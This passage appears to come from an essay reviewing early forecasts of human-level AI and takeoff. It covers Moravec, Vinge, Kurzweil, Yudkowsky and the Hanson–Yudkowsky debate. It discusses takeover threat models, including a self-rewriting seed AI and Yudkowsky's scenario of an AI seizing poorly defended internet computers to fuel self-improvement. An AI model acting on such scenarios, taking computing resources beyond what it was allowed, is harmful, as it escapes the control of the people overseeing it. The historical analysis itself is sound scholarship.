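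### Moravec's revisions

Moravec's date changed a good deal before it settled.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second to match the brain | Machine he had in mind | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | a million linked chips, built by an Apollo-scale project for a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | a supercomputer, with the effort spent on weapons laboratories | about 2000 |
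| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | a $10,000 computer | about 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | a $1,000 personal computer | by about 2030 |

The table follows what Moravec recalled in 2004, and earlier documents mostly support it. In 1976 he wrote that computers were a million times too weak and that the gap "could be closed in a decade". In *Mind Children* (1988) he was a little bolder than he remembered, predicting that a $10 million supercomputer would reach the 10 trillion operations per second before 2010 and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030.

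Moravec's first two dates depended on someone paying for a crash programme. When nobody did, he based the date on ordinary market prices instead, which moved it back by decades. In the 1990s he raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain tenfold, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. The date hardly moved, since computing costs were by then falling faster than before. These two large revisions happened to cancel out, so the forecast's stability over ten years is little evidence that it was well founded.

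These dates were for hardware, and Moravec expected the robots themselves to take longer. In *Rise of the Robots*, an article from about 1999, he wrote that a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being would exist by 2040. According to the article's subheading, robots would begin to rival human intelligence in 2050.

In the 1998 paper, Moravec acknowledged that it "may seem rash" to expect fully intelligent machines within a few decades, when computers had barely matched insects after half a century. He reported that many long-time AI researchers scoffed and suggested a few centuries instead. He was convinced all the same, but in a reply to commentators, Moravec (1998) said he was better at making up ideas than fighting for them and preferred to leave the battle to others.

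### Vinge's window

Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University while writing science fiction. He first used the word "singularity" on a panel at an AI conference in 1982. In *Superhuman Imagination*, a 2007 interview with Reason, he said he had probably not come across I. J. Good's 1965 paper until the 1990s. He traced the idea to the science fiction he had grown up with, whose writers had often imagined superintelligence but seldom set it in the near future.

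The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already used the word "singularity" in a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann. He recalled a conversation with him about the ever-accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, thought von Neumann had meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it people would get only "a glut of technical riches".

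Vinge presented the essay at a symposium sponsored by NASA in March 1993. He concluded from the steady improvement of hardware that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. So that his own predicted date could not keep moving later, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

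Vinge explained why he thought the date was uncertain. At an August 1992 workshop he cited, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, which is close to Vinge's own window. But one minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, and another suspected that they might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubled every 18 months, hardware would match the brain about 35 years later under the second view than under the first. Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought machines would become self-aware only once the hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain.

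Once that happened, he expected a runaway like the one Good had described. The event might surprise even the researchers who caused it, and "a month or two (or a day or two)" later we would be in the posthuman era.

Vinge also wrote that maybe the singularity "won't happen at all." If neurons did far more computing than most people believed, or if philosophical critics of machine intelligence were right, nobody would be able to automate the design work needed for further progress in hardware. Hardware performance would then begin to level off in the early 2000s. By Moravec's account, this did not happen. He found that computing costs had fallen faster in the 1990s than before, and in 2004 Virginia Tech built a machine that performed more than 10 trillion operations per second for a record low price.

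In 2003 Vinge added notes to the essay, which appear in the version printed as Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*. He still found the window reasonable, but he thought he had missed the strongest argument against the singularity, which was that people might build the hardware and never manage to organise the parts. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the maximum effectiveness of software grows with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount to that maximum, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only linear progress in what machines could do. This possibility weakened his 1993 test, since hardware could keep improving for years while the software failed.

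He sounded less certain in his talks from the following years than the essay's reputation suggests. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) warned programmers, "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated," and offered them four scenarios instead, including one in which computers fail and another in which hardware levels off and programmers live with old software forever. He called the singularity "a little extreme" but the most likely non-disastrous future. That September, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he said it was "not at all a sure thing".

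In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) said he still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, then described what would happen if it never came. Large software projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could disguise it. Buyers would lose interest in faster hardware that nobody could exploit, and manufacturers would slow down even where physics still allowed progress. In 2040, elderly nerds in old-folks' homes would be asking where the singularity was.

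Vinge, who died in 2024, took the idea seriously throughout but never claimed to be sure of it. He also kept to his date of 2030. In 2011 he told John Ottinger, in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, that he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by then, barring catastrophes such as nuclear war. In Think:Act Magazine's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), he gave the same date, on the condition that the singularity was possible at all.

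The thirty years Vinge allowed in the first of his two 1993 statements ended in March 2023 without a machine that surpassed people in general. The window in his second statement runs to the end of 2030. He said he would be surprised if it closed with no singularity and no catastrophe, but he never attached a probability to "surprised", so it is hard to say how badly that outcome would count against him.

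Vinge's forecast could come true by any of four routes: AI, computer networks and their users, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely much easier than building AI. On a loose reading, the forecast had already come true when he wrote it, if he was right that a PhD with a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. The definition in his 2007 talk is much stricter, requiring creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension".

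### A smooth curve or a sudden break

Moravec was at the 1982 conference where Vinge introduced the word "singularity". In a 2008 interview printed in Orban (2024), *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalled that Moravec agreed with everything except the term. Moravec said the transition would be smooth and intelligible to someone taking part: "I intend to ride that curve".

Vinge later described the disagreement as one between "hard" and "soft" takeoff. In the 2003 notes, a hard takeoff lasts a few hundred hours and a soft one takes decades, perhaps more than a century. In September 2005 he gave under 100 hours for a hard takeoff and years for a soft one, and listed both Kurzweil and Moravec under soft. Kurzweil expected computing to keep accelerating smoothly and people to eventually merge with their machines, so that at no point would one leave the other behind.

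Vinge thought a hard takeoff was plausible and even likely, and the prospect frightened him. But in 2008 he told David Orban only that it was imaginable. He said that most of his friends who discussed the singularity considered a hundred-hour takeoff "terribly unlikely".

He argued mainly by analogy. Early humans learned to hunt new prey far faster than another animal could have evolved to do it, and something smarter than us might have a similar advantage over us. He also mentioned the Slammer worm, a malicious program that reached most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about 20 minutes. But Slammer was only copying itself, which is much easier than designing something better, and early humans changed their world over thousands of years. The analogies make it plausible that a takeoff would be fast compared with human history, but they give no particular reason to expect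 it to take only a hundred hours.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil made the most predictions of the three. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains forecasts for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh tested the forecasts for 2009, which they divided into 172 statements. They gave each of nine volunteers a list in random order and asked them to judge as many statements as they could. A statement passed if it had come true by 2011, which allowed two extra years.

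The volunteers made 531 judgements, of which 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false". They could not classify the remaining 11%. One volunteer judged all 172 statements and so made almost a third of the judgements, but averaging the results by volunteer changed the percentages by only about one point. A second group, working without randomised lists, was harsher, rating 57% of the statements false or weakly false.

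Armstrong and colleagues considered the combined success rate of 42% impressive, because many of the statements were specific. In one, Kurzweil predicted that people would harvest the spare capacity of computers on the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. They admitted that it is very hard to judge in hindsight how obvious a prediction was in 1999, and they had no other forecaster's predictions to compare with Kurzweil's. He also attached no probabilities to the statements, so the score cannot show whether he was well calibrated.

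Reviews that Kurzweil himself commissioned scored his predictions much higher, at 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%). Armstrong and colleagues concluded that he made poor use of feedback, and that his model of steady exponential growth in computing deserved more trust than his personal judgement. They limited this praise to computing. Kurzweil had extended his "Law of Accelerating Returns" to biological evolution and the whole history of technology, where a meteor or a second Black Death could easily have changed the timetable. Armstrong and colleagues could find no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed it.

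The test covers predictions made ten years ahead, mostly about what people would do with better computers. It is fair evidence that Kurzweil could extend a hardware trend that far, but we can learn very little from it about when human-level AI will arrive or what will follow.

### When the hardware arrived

The hardware forecasts did well. When Moravec first estimated the brain's computing power at 10 trillion operations per second, matching it would have taken ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers, which were then among the fastest in the world. *Mind Children* predicted that a $10 million machine would be that fast before 2010. Virginia Tech's cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers reached that speed in 2004 for about $6 million.

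Human-level AI did not arrive in 2004 or in the next two decades. By 2004 Moravec had raised his estimate tenfold, so the cluster fell short of his newer figure. He could also answer that AI researchers were not using such machines. His own company's self-navigating vehicles carried computers that performed about a billion operations per second, which he compared to the brain of a guppy. But if human-level AI depends on who has the computers and what they try to do with them, the date when the hardware exists doesn't determine the date of human-level AI.

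His forecasts for robots were less accurate. *Rise of the Robots* predicted that by 2010, mobile robots as big as people, with the cognitive abilities of a lizard, would dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. No robots of that kind were doing people's housework in 2010.

Moravec's own forecast gave reason to doubt the $1,000 threshold from the start. He predicted in 1998 that powerful computers "at the factory" would train programs on large sets of examples, and that developers would copy the results into many cheaper machines. AI companies now work in much this way. A developer who can spread the cost of training over millions of users doesn't need to wait until a brain's worth of computing costs less than a personal computer. Human-level AI could therefore come before Moravec's threshold if somebody spends enough, or long after it if the methods are missing.

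Moravec was right, though, that more computing power would make learning more important and let AI do things that had seemed impossible. He compared progress to a rising flood that had already covered arithmetic and was reaching the foothills of chess and theorem-proving. He expected it to cover the peaks, which included hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within another half-century. If AI does master abilities one at a time as computers improve, people will see human-level AI approaching for years, and the takeoff may be gradual.

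However, if software lags behind hardware, as Vinge expected, the delay makes an abrupt takeoff more likely, even though it also makes the forecast date wrong. Suppose the crucial program comes ten years after computers match the brain, and computing power doubles every 18 months. By then, the same money will buy about 100 times the computing power the program needs to think at human speed. Its owners could run it 100 times faster, or run 100 copies, almost at once. This argument assumes that AI is waiting for one missing insight and does not improve in small steps, and we can't tell from the price of computers whether that is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also forecast an early date from the hardware trend, expected an abrupt takeoff.

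## Eliezer Yudkowsky's early forecasts, 1996–2008

Yudkowsky was about seventeen in November 1996, when he put an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" on the web. Laurel Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes its opening, in which he works out what happens to computing speed once AIs do the research. Speed doubles every two years, so two years after AIs match human researchers, their own speed doubles. They can then do two years' work in one, and the next doubling takes twelve months. The one after that takes six months, then three, and so on:

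2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The machines' thinking speed therefore becomes infinite four years after they match people. This is the k = 2 case of the growth formula in the first section. The first two doublings take three of the four years and make the machines only four times as fast as people, so nearly all of the explosion happens in the last year. According to Chalmers, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had already set out this argument in 1985.

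Yudkowsky also wrote that if we plug in current computing speeds, the doubling time and the brain's processing power, "the numbers match in: 2021". Later that month, in *Nanotechnology*, an email to someone *Fortune* had interviewed on the subject, Yudkowsky (1996) gave figures that would produce this date. He put the brain at 10^17 operations per second, a thousand times Moravec's later estimate, and current computers at 10^12. Closing that gap takes about 16.6 doublings, or 25 years at 18 months each, which gives 2021. With a first doubling of 18 months, the series adds up to three years, and in the email he expected the singularity in "approximately 2025". So 2021 was probably his date for hardware that matches the brain, with the singularity a few years later.

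### Objections to the series

Yudkowsky defended the arithmetic on the mailing list of the Extropians, enthusiasts for technologies that would take people beyond human limits. The economist Robin Hanson had pointed out there that each gain in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to make it. On 16 November 1996, Yudkowsky replied that machines could improve faster than any task got harder: "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". Moore's Law here means the regular doubling of computer power.

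This is true only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last. If each one takes r times as much work, it lasts r/2 times as long as the one before, and the whole series lasts 4/(2 − r) years. If r is 1, as Yudkowsky assumed, we get his four years. If r is 1.5, the series takes eight years, and if r is 2 or more, it never ends. In his reply, Yudkowsky therefore assumed what Hanson had questioned.

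The next day, Hanson (1996) added that computer power is not the same as smartness. He also asked for an argument that power would double every two "subjective" years, meaning years as the machines experience them. That step assumes that only thinking takes time, so it ignores delays such as building a chip factory, which are the kind Toby Ord's theorem is about. Another member, Eugene Leitl (1996), denied that computer power was still doubling and said it was already in the "saturation zone", which was wrong on Moravec's figures for the late 1990s.

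By 28 November Yudkowsky was calling his own arguments "actually totally implausible". He thought them too optimistic because exponential growth runs into limits, which is why a dish of bacteria doesn't outweigh the world after four days. He also thought them too pessimistic, because bacteria can't think. In September 1998 he told the list that the series "does not describe a plausible situation" (Yudkowsky 1998). He said nothing justified the endless doublings or the assumption that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as human researchers. He had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback and to serve as a minimum case.

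### How sure he was

Yudkowsky gave up the arithmetic much more readily than the conclusion. In December 1996, after list members had called the singularity a "silly meme" and warned that it could lead to cultishness, he replied that he could see why it "looks like religious ecstasy to the rest of you". He knew how far-fetched he sounded, but he still held that there would be a singularity if technology held out, and that "Every argument you can muster against it is derived from your merely human mind". He granted that he might be as wrong as his critics, but by discounting objections because humans made them, he left himself no way of finding out whether he was.

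Yudkowsky was also confident that the new minds, which he called Powers, would be good. He explained his reasoning in a message the following day. An intelligent being benefits from asking what justifies its goals, he argued, and one that questions all of them will eventually look for a goal that justifies itself. If human lives have objective meaning, it will know, so "the Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off". If our lives have no such meaning, he wrote, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether the Powers ground us up for spare atoms. He admitted that his earlier statements had sounded like faith, but said that they rested on a good deal of unpublished thinking. This belief made speed seem harmless. He had already given readers "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" as an interim meaning of life when he announced the essay in November.

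### From faster hardware to self-rewriting software

Max More, a leading Extropian, was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that vastly superhuman AI would immediately follow. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised. His answer, which did not rely on faster chips, was a "seed AI", a program that starts out less able than a person but can redesign itself. Its intelligence depends on its computing power and on how efficiently it turns that power into intelligence. Each gain in intelligence lets it make its own code more efficient, but if the gains shrink at each round, the program gets stuck.

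Yudkowsky expected a self-improving program to get stuck below human level, where it could tune its code but did not yet understand its overall design. He predicted that once it understood that design, "a sharp snap upwards" would carry it quickly past human ability, because an AI with all the abilities of a person would also have a computer's strengths. He compared it to a Garry Kasparov who could wonder where to put his queen and have a million moves examined for him in a fraction of a second.

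Yudkowsky then gave an argument for More's position, which was that all people have roughly similar intelligence, and this might mean there is a barrier at that level. He replied that genes lay down the design of the brain and the brain does not redesign itself, so the human level is little evidence of where a self-improving program would stop. This is a fair answer to that argument, but it is not evidence that the program would keep improving. He twice wrote that More "could be right", and he called his own claim that the last barrier lay below human level "just a guess". He also described how an AI might stay at human level for years if it was already using all the available computing power about as well as its makers could manage, though he thought such a delay would last ten years at most.

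These hedges show that he had considered the other side, but he wrote much more confidently about his own abilities. In the September message to the list, he claimed that, given computing power equal to the brain's and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could have a transhuman AI running within five years. The singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. He believed it would happen "Because I, personally, think I can do it". This takeoff was considerably shorter than in the 1996 series, which had taken four years from human level, and he offered no calculation for the new figure.

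Others on the list found such claims hard to judge. In a discussion of Vinge's ideas that month (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hanson said that Yudkowsky's analysis rested on a "concept of a few big wins", whereas progress in AI seemed to him to need many small insights. He complained that many people saw big, fast change coming but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Vinge was closer to Yudkowsky's view. He said in the same discussion that a very hard takeoff would be his most likely outcome if he were betting, which he called "really foolish".

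### 2005, 2010 and the race with nanotechnology

Around 1999 Yudkowsky moved his forecasts much earlier, largely because of nanotechnology, which meant building machines atom by atom. Ben Garfinkel (2022) writes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that, until at least 1999, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would probably arrive suddenly and lead to human extinction by default. Yudkowsky's "own guess" for its arrival was "no later than 2010", and he spoke of "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse". He believed that Eric Drexler, the field's best-known advocate, was then suggesting 2013.

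Yudkowsky thought the only escape from destructive technologies such as nanotechnology was to build a superintelligence first. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set a target of 2010 for this, with 2005 "being preferable". He explained that these dates were the probable deadline for beating the more destructive technologies and "not the most likely date". He wrote that nobody could count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020. He also planned for failure, with survival stations in space and a less clever AI design that would rely on the enormously powerful computers nanotechnology would bring. The missed target is therefore poor evidence that he misjudged AI timelines, but better evidence that he misjudged nanotechnology, because the urgency came from a nanotechnology forecast that proved wrong.

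By 2001 Yudkowsky had helped to set up the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, and had decided that a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had thought. That year he predicted, in a passage Garfinkel quotes, that the institute's "final stage AI" would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute was also developing a programming language called Flare, which, according to its documentation, would solve problems that programmers could not realistically solve in any other language. As late as 2005, Yudkowsky wrote that his new theory of AI might let the project get by with a few people, so long as they were brilliant.

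No such AI had appeared by 2010 or by the end of 2020. Yudkowsky's fifteen-year range was wide, and he attached no probability to it, but he expected the AI in the first half, so he presumably thought it unlikely to fall outside the range. The failed forecast is also evidence about his view of takeoff, which it would not be if he had based it only on computer prices. He thought a small team could build an AI soon because he thought a few deep insights would be enough. The same belief makes it plausible that an AI with those insights could suddenly improve itself. If progress needs many small advances and a great deal of computing, as Hanson partly suspected, then a small team is less likely to build an AI soon, and the AI is less likely to improve itself suddenly.

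Yudkowsky expected some of this to look foolish later. He wrote in the plan that his existing ideas were enough to reach the goal, but that he was sure people would "look back on that in five years and laugh our heads off". But he also wrote that he intended to spend his life carrying out the plan, and he has made the subject his life's work, which is strong evidence that he meant it.

### What Yudkowsky took back

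The first major belief Yudkowsky abandoned was that an AI would automatically be benevolent. The abstract of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treats whether an AI will be helpful or hostile as an open question, and benevolence as something its designers have to produce. He later wrote about his early errors, most fully in a series of essays in 2008, and according to Garfinkel he disavowed everything he had written before 2003. Garfinkel reads the essays as mainly about why Yudkowsky took so long to become extremely worried about AI. Yudkowsky's main criticism of his plan to build an AI was that he had ignored how difficult and important it was to give it the right aims.

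In 1996 Yudkowsky wanted the singularity as soon as possible because he believed the Powers would be ethical. Once he stopped believing that, he saw a rapid takeoff as a reason for alarm, since people would have little time to correct a machine with the wrong aims.

People still disagree about whether Yudkowsky has faced up to the dates he got wrong. Garfinkel thought that he had never publicly treated them as evidence about his own judgement. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had said dozens of times that he no longer endorsed his pre-2002 views, and had openly accepted that the predictions were wrong. Both may be right, because a person can withdraw a forecast and still be just as confident in the next one.

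Yudkowsky continued to expect an intelligence explosion after discarding the argument he had first published for it. He later wrote on his website that the kind of singularity he worked on "has little to do with Moore's Law", and presented Good's idea of an AI that rewrites itself as the real issue. His 2007 essay against extending smooth hardware curves criticised something close to what he had done in 1996. Keeping the conclusion wasn't necessarily a fault, since he had offered the argument about self-rewriting software by 1998, but it suggests that his confidence never depended much on the hardware arithmetic.

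Some outsiders still found his remaining views absurd. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a writer who had interviewed him in 2008 listed him among smart people who believe "preposterous" things, along with a geneticist who believes Jesus rose from the dead.

### Whether the early misses show a bias

Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, wrote his post after Yudkowsky began saying publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. He argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's risk estimates more weight than those of others who had long thought about the subject. He thought the nanotechnology forecast and the plan to build an AI by about 2010 showed a tendency to make dramatic claims with too much confidence. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he last revised the nanotechnology essay,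 but thought the case was still relevant because Yudkowsky had thought hard about the subject, had devoted his working life to it, and was now making a very similar prediction about a different technology.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. Garfinkel had not read all of the works in full, and he thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. Because he chose the examples for having failed, they can't be used to estimate how often Yudkowsky was wrong, but the 2001 prediction does show that Yudkowsky was once very confident and mistaken about the matters on which he based his career. The original works are more mixed than the examples suggest. Yudkowsky was surest that a singularity would come and that he could bring it about, and he was noticeably more careful about the steps in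 between.

After the discussion, Garfinkel clarified that high confidence in a fast takeoff was, in his view, unreasonable in the early and middle 2000s because its proponents had not yet dealt with many possible counterarguments. Some of these later changed people's minds when others published them. He did not say that a fast takeoff was impossible or that experts had rejected it. Hanson had already made one of the most important counterarguments in 1996, when he wrote in a few sentences that each improvement may be harder than the last. Yudkowsky's reply did not address this. He answered More's objection more carefully and came away less certain.

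In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the whole method. He argued that breaking new ground is very different from forecasting next year's events, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". People who never make large claims have no failed ones to be judged on. Ngo thought most readers should give Yudkowsky's views more weight, because Yudkowsky had identified the right questions before almost anyone else and many people had since moved towards his position. But he agreed there was a good case that Yudkowsky was overconfident, and proposed correcting for this before relying on Yudkowsky's worldview.

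Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative but denied that this made his probabilities reliable. Suppose someone had said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates, though to nowhere near 50%. They had moved towards the forecaster's view, but the forecaster may still have been overconfident. Garfinkel also noted that one way to be early with an idea is to believe it before the evidence justifies it.

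How much this matters depends on what we use a forecast for. Someone who found an important idea early has earned attention when we choose what to study, even if his numbers are too high. But the numbers matter a great deal when we decide how to divide money between dangers. Another commenter gave the example of preventing a pandemic that could end humanity. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone anyway, that work makes a difference in only one future in 10,000, but if the chance is 50%, it could matter in half of them.

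Yudkowsky's critic and his defender both thought he tended to be overconfident, so they were closer on his calibration than their argument suggests. Garfinkel's remaining examples come mostly from 2008 onwards, starting with the debate in which Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on how a small project could outpace the rest of the world.

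## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and how it has been judged since

In November 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began a month-long debate about takeoff on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they shared. Hanson, by then at George Mason University, argued from the economics of growth, and Yudkowsky from his ideas about self-rewriting software. They debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a transcript of the 2011 debate and some later writing. "Foom" was their name for a takeoff that is fast and local.

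Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson wrote that their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put this at less than 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. Yudkowsky's own estimate seems to have been much higher, since he wrote two weeks later that we were "likely to see" a fast, local rise in ability.

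Hanson thought the idea improbable but worth guarding against. In 2011 he told the audience that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody ought to be working on it. He also noted that most AI researchers disagreed with Yudkowsky about the danger. He thought that if they had agreed, governments would probably have regulated AI as severely as nuclear weapons.

### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden, local rise

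Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He used "local" to mean that one AI would become far more capable than anything else, and could soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop. He argued that evolution built the human brain and the brain built science, but science has not yet rebuilt the brain. An AI that could rewrite its own code would close this loop. He compared this to using the interest from a bond to buy more bonds, which makes your total receipts grow exponentially, whereas they grow in a straight line if you spend the interest every year.

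Yudkowsky did not think anyone could calculate an AI's path this way, and he now found his 1996 question about computers doing the research "horrifyingly naive". But he still concluded that a process feeding back on itself so strongly should either stall or explode. A compiler that optimises its own code gets faster once and then stops improving. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes to itself and then stalled. Yudkowsky wrote that growth would continue at a moderate pace only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, which he called an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

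The growth formula in the first section suggests that a takeoff could be spread over years under a wider range of conditions, since k can be somewhat below or above 1. Hanson made a related point from economic history, writing that dozens of factors usually speed one another up, yet growth is usually exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A foom would need a feedback loop much stronger than everything working against it.

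Yudkowsky's evidence for such a strong loop came mainly from evolution. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and evolution did not take longer and longer over each step towards it. He inferred that evolution, a blind process, had met no visible barrier below the human level, and he saw no reason to expect one just above it, because human thinking has many obvious flaws that a designer could correct. He also argued that people are probably not much cleverer than the minimum needed for a technological civilisation, because if a less intelligent species could have built one, it would have done so first.

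Hanson doubted that visible flaws meant easy progress. "Just because I can tell that a car's bumper is too heavy", he wrote, doesn't mean "I have any idea how to make a car." The evidence from evolution makes a barrier below human level less likely, but it is much weaker evidence about how hard the next improvements are to find.

Yudkowsky thought an AI might also take off by acquiring more hardware. An AI that was improving itself very slowly might take over poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it improve only ten times faster, every later improvement would also run on the larger supply of computers. Self-improvement that had been too weak to sustain itself might then become self-sustaining, as a nuclear chain reaction can when someone adds uranium to the pile.

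Yudkowsky also argued that a takeoff of a week sounds extreme only because people think slowly. A two-gigahertz processor can perform about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century. He thought it would be a coincidence if the number an AI needed fell between these two figures, so takeoff would probably take either less than a week or more than a century, and if it took more than a century, a faster AI would overtake the slower one. He called this a naive version of the argument, and it works only if the speed of thinking limits progress, rather than experiments, training runs or chip manufacturing.

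### Hanson's case for shared growth

Hanson began the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to improve computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users.

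Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not fed back strongly enough into their own improvement, because they left the inventors' brains unchanged. He thought the rise of human intelligence was a closer precedent, and in that case one species did take over.

Hanson thought growth would probably speed up sharply. He counted four earlier jumps in the pace of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. If the pattern held, another jump was likely within a century. It would take a few years at most, after which the world economy would double every week to every month. At one doubling a month, output grows about 4,000-fold in a year. He put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

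Scott Alexander, who read the debate as it happened in 2008, recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with people improving technologies over decades or centuries. Alexander fairly describes where Hanson thought improvements came from, but Hanson expected the economy to grow far faster than it did in either revolution. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about speed, but they disagreed more about whether the takeoff would be local.

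The 2011 debate was about whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. Hanson thought early humans had displaced their rivals almost completely. In his view, farming had spread about half by farmers taking territory and half by their neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained some advantage from industrialising early but did not take over the world. Hanson believed knowledge now leaks much more easily than it did among early humans, so the next leader should find it harder to get far ahead.

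Hanson also did a rough calculation. If a project found twenty deep insights in a row, each doubling its AI's effectiveness, the AI would become about a million times as effective. Hanson thought this was nowhere near enough. He took the world's population as roughly ten billion, so an AI that started below the level of one person would have to improve by a factor of more than ten billion to outweigh everyone. That would take more than 33 doublings, and he had seen no sign of so many powerful insights in AI research. Yudkowsky thought programmers would spend some years bringing the AI to a critical point. He estimated that a further improvement of between a hundredfold and a millionfold would then be enough for it to develop nanotechnology, which would multiply its power again.

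They also differed on method. Hanson wanted to use only concepts that had already worked in many familiar cases, because it is easy to invent a theory that fits the past. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted human intelligence using only concepts tested before it existed. Hanson admitted that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. This is a weakness in his rule, but Yudkowsky's alternative was to trust an untested theory about an event nobody had seen.

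### How the claims have fared

The table compares their main expectations with events up to late 2026.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the advances? | a small team | a large industry | closer to Hanson |
| What do they depend on? | a few deep insights | accumulated knowledge and many small improvements | mixed, but closer to Hanson |
| How general are the systems? | one mind that can learn many jobs | many specialised systems | closer to Yudkowsky |
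| Do improvements spread? | mostly not | yes, through common standards | closer to Hanson for methods, disputed for learned knowledge |
| Which comes first? | designed AI | brain emulation | closer to Yudkowsky |
| What happens once AI can strongly improve itself? | one system leaves the rest behind | the whole economy speeds up | untested |

In 2011 Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", built by a team much like the small AI projects of the time. The leading developers of 2026 are large companies with enormous computing budgets. He had guessed in 2008 that a mind of roughly human ability could run on an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996. Nobody has refuted this, because it concerns the best program anyone could write, but it was a poor guide to how researchers would make progress. Hanson was much closer when he wrote that AI succeeds once hardware is cheap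 enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". Researchers did roughly that in 2012, when they trained a much larger neural network on graphics processors. Their success is usually taken as the start of the deep-learning boom.

Yudkowsky had even listed a similar plan among the ways people convinced themselves that they could build AI without understanding intelligence. The plan was to buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural networks on it. He granted that two other methods on his list, copying the brain and simulating evolution, would work eventually, but he did not say so of this one. He later attributed the field's reliance on huge amounts of computing to the limitations of its researchers, not to anything basic about computer science. That may be true, but a forecast of AI progress has to take those limitations into account.

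The evidence on insight and accumulated knowledge is more mixed. In 2011 Yudkowsky argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of it apparently junk, and only some of its thirty thousand genes concern the brain. He thought AI might need about ten more major insights. Hanson had already compared the brain to New York City, which he thought was powerful because it contains a vast amount of stuff. The genome limits how complicated the brain's initial design can be, but a person also spends about twenty years learning from other people.

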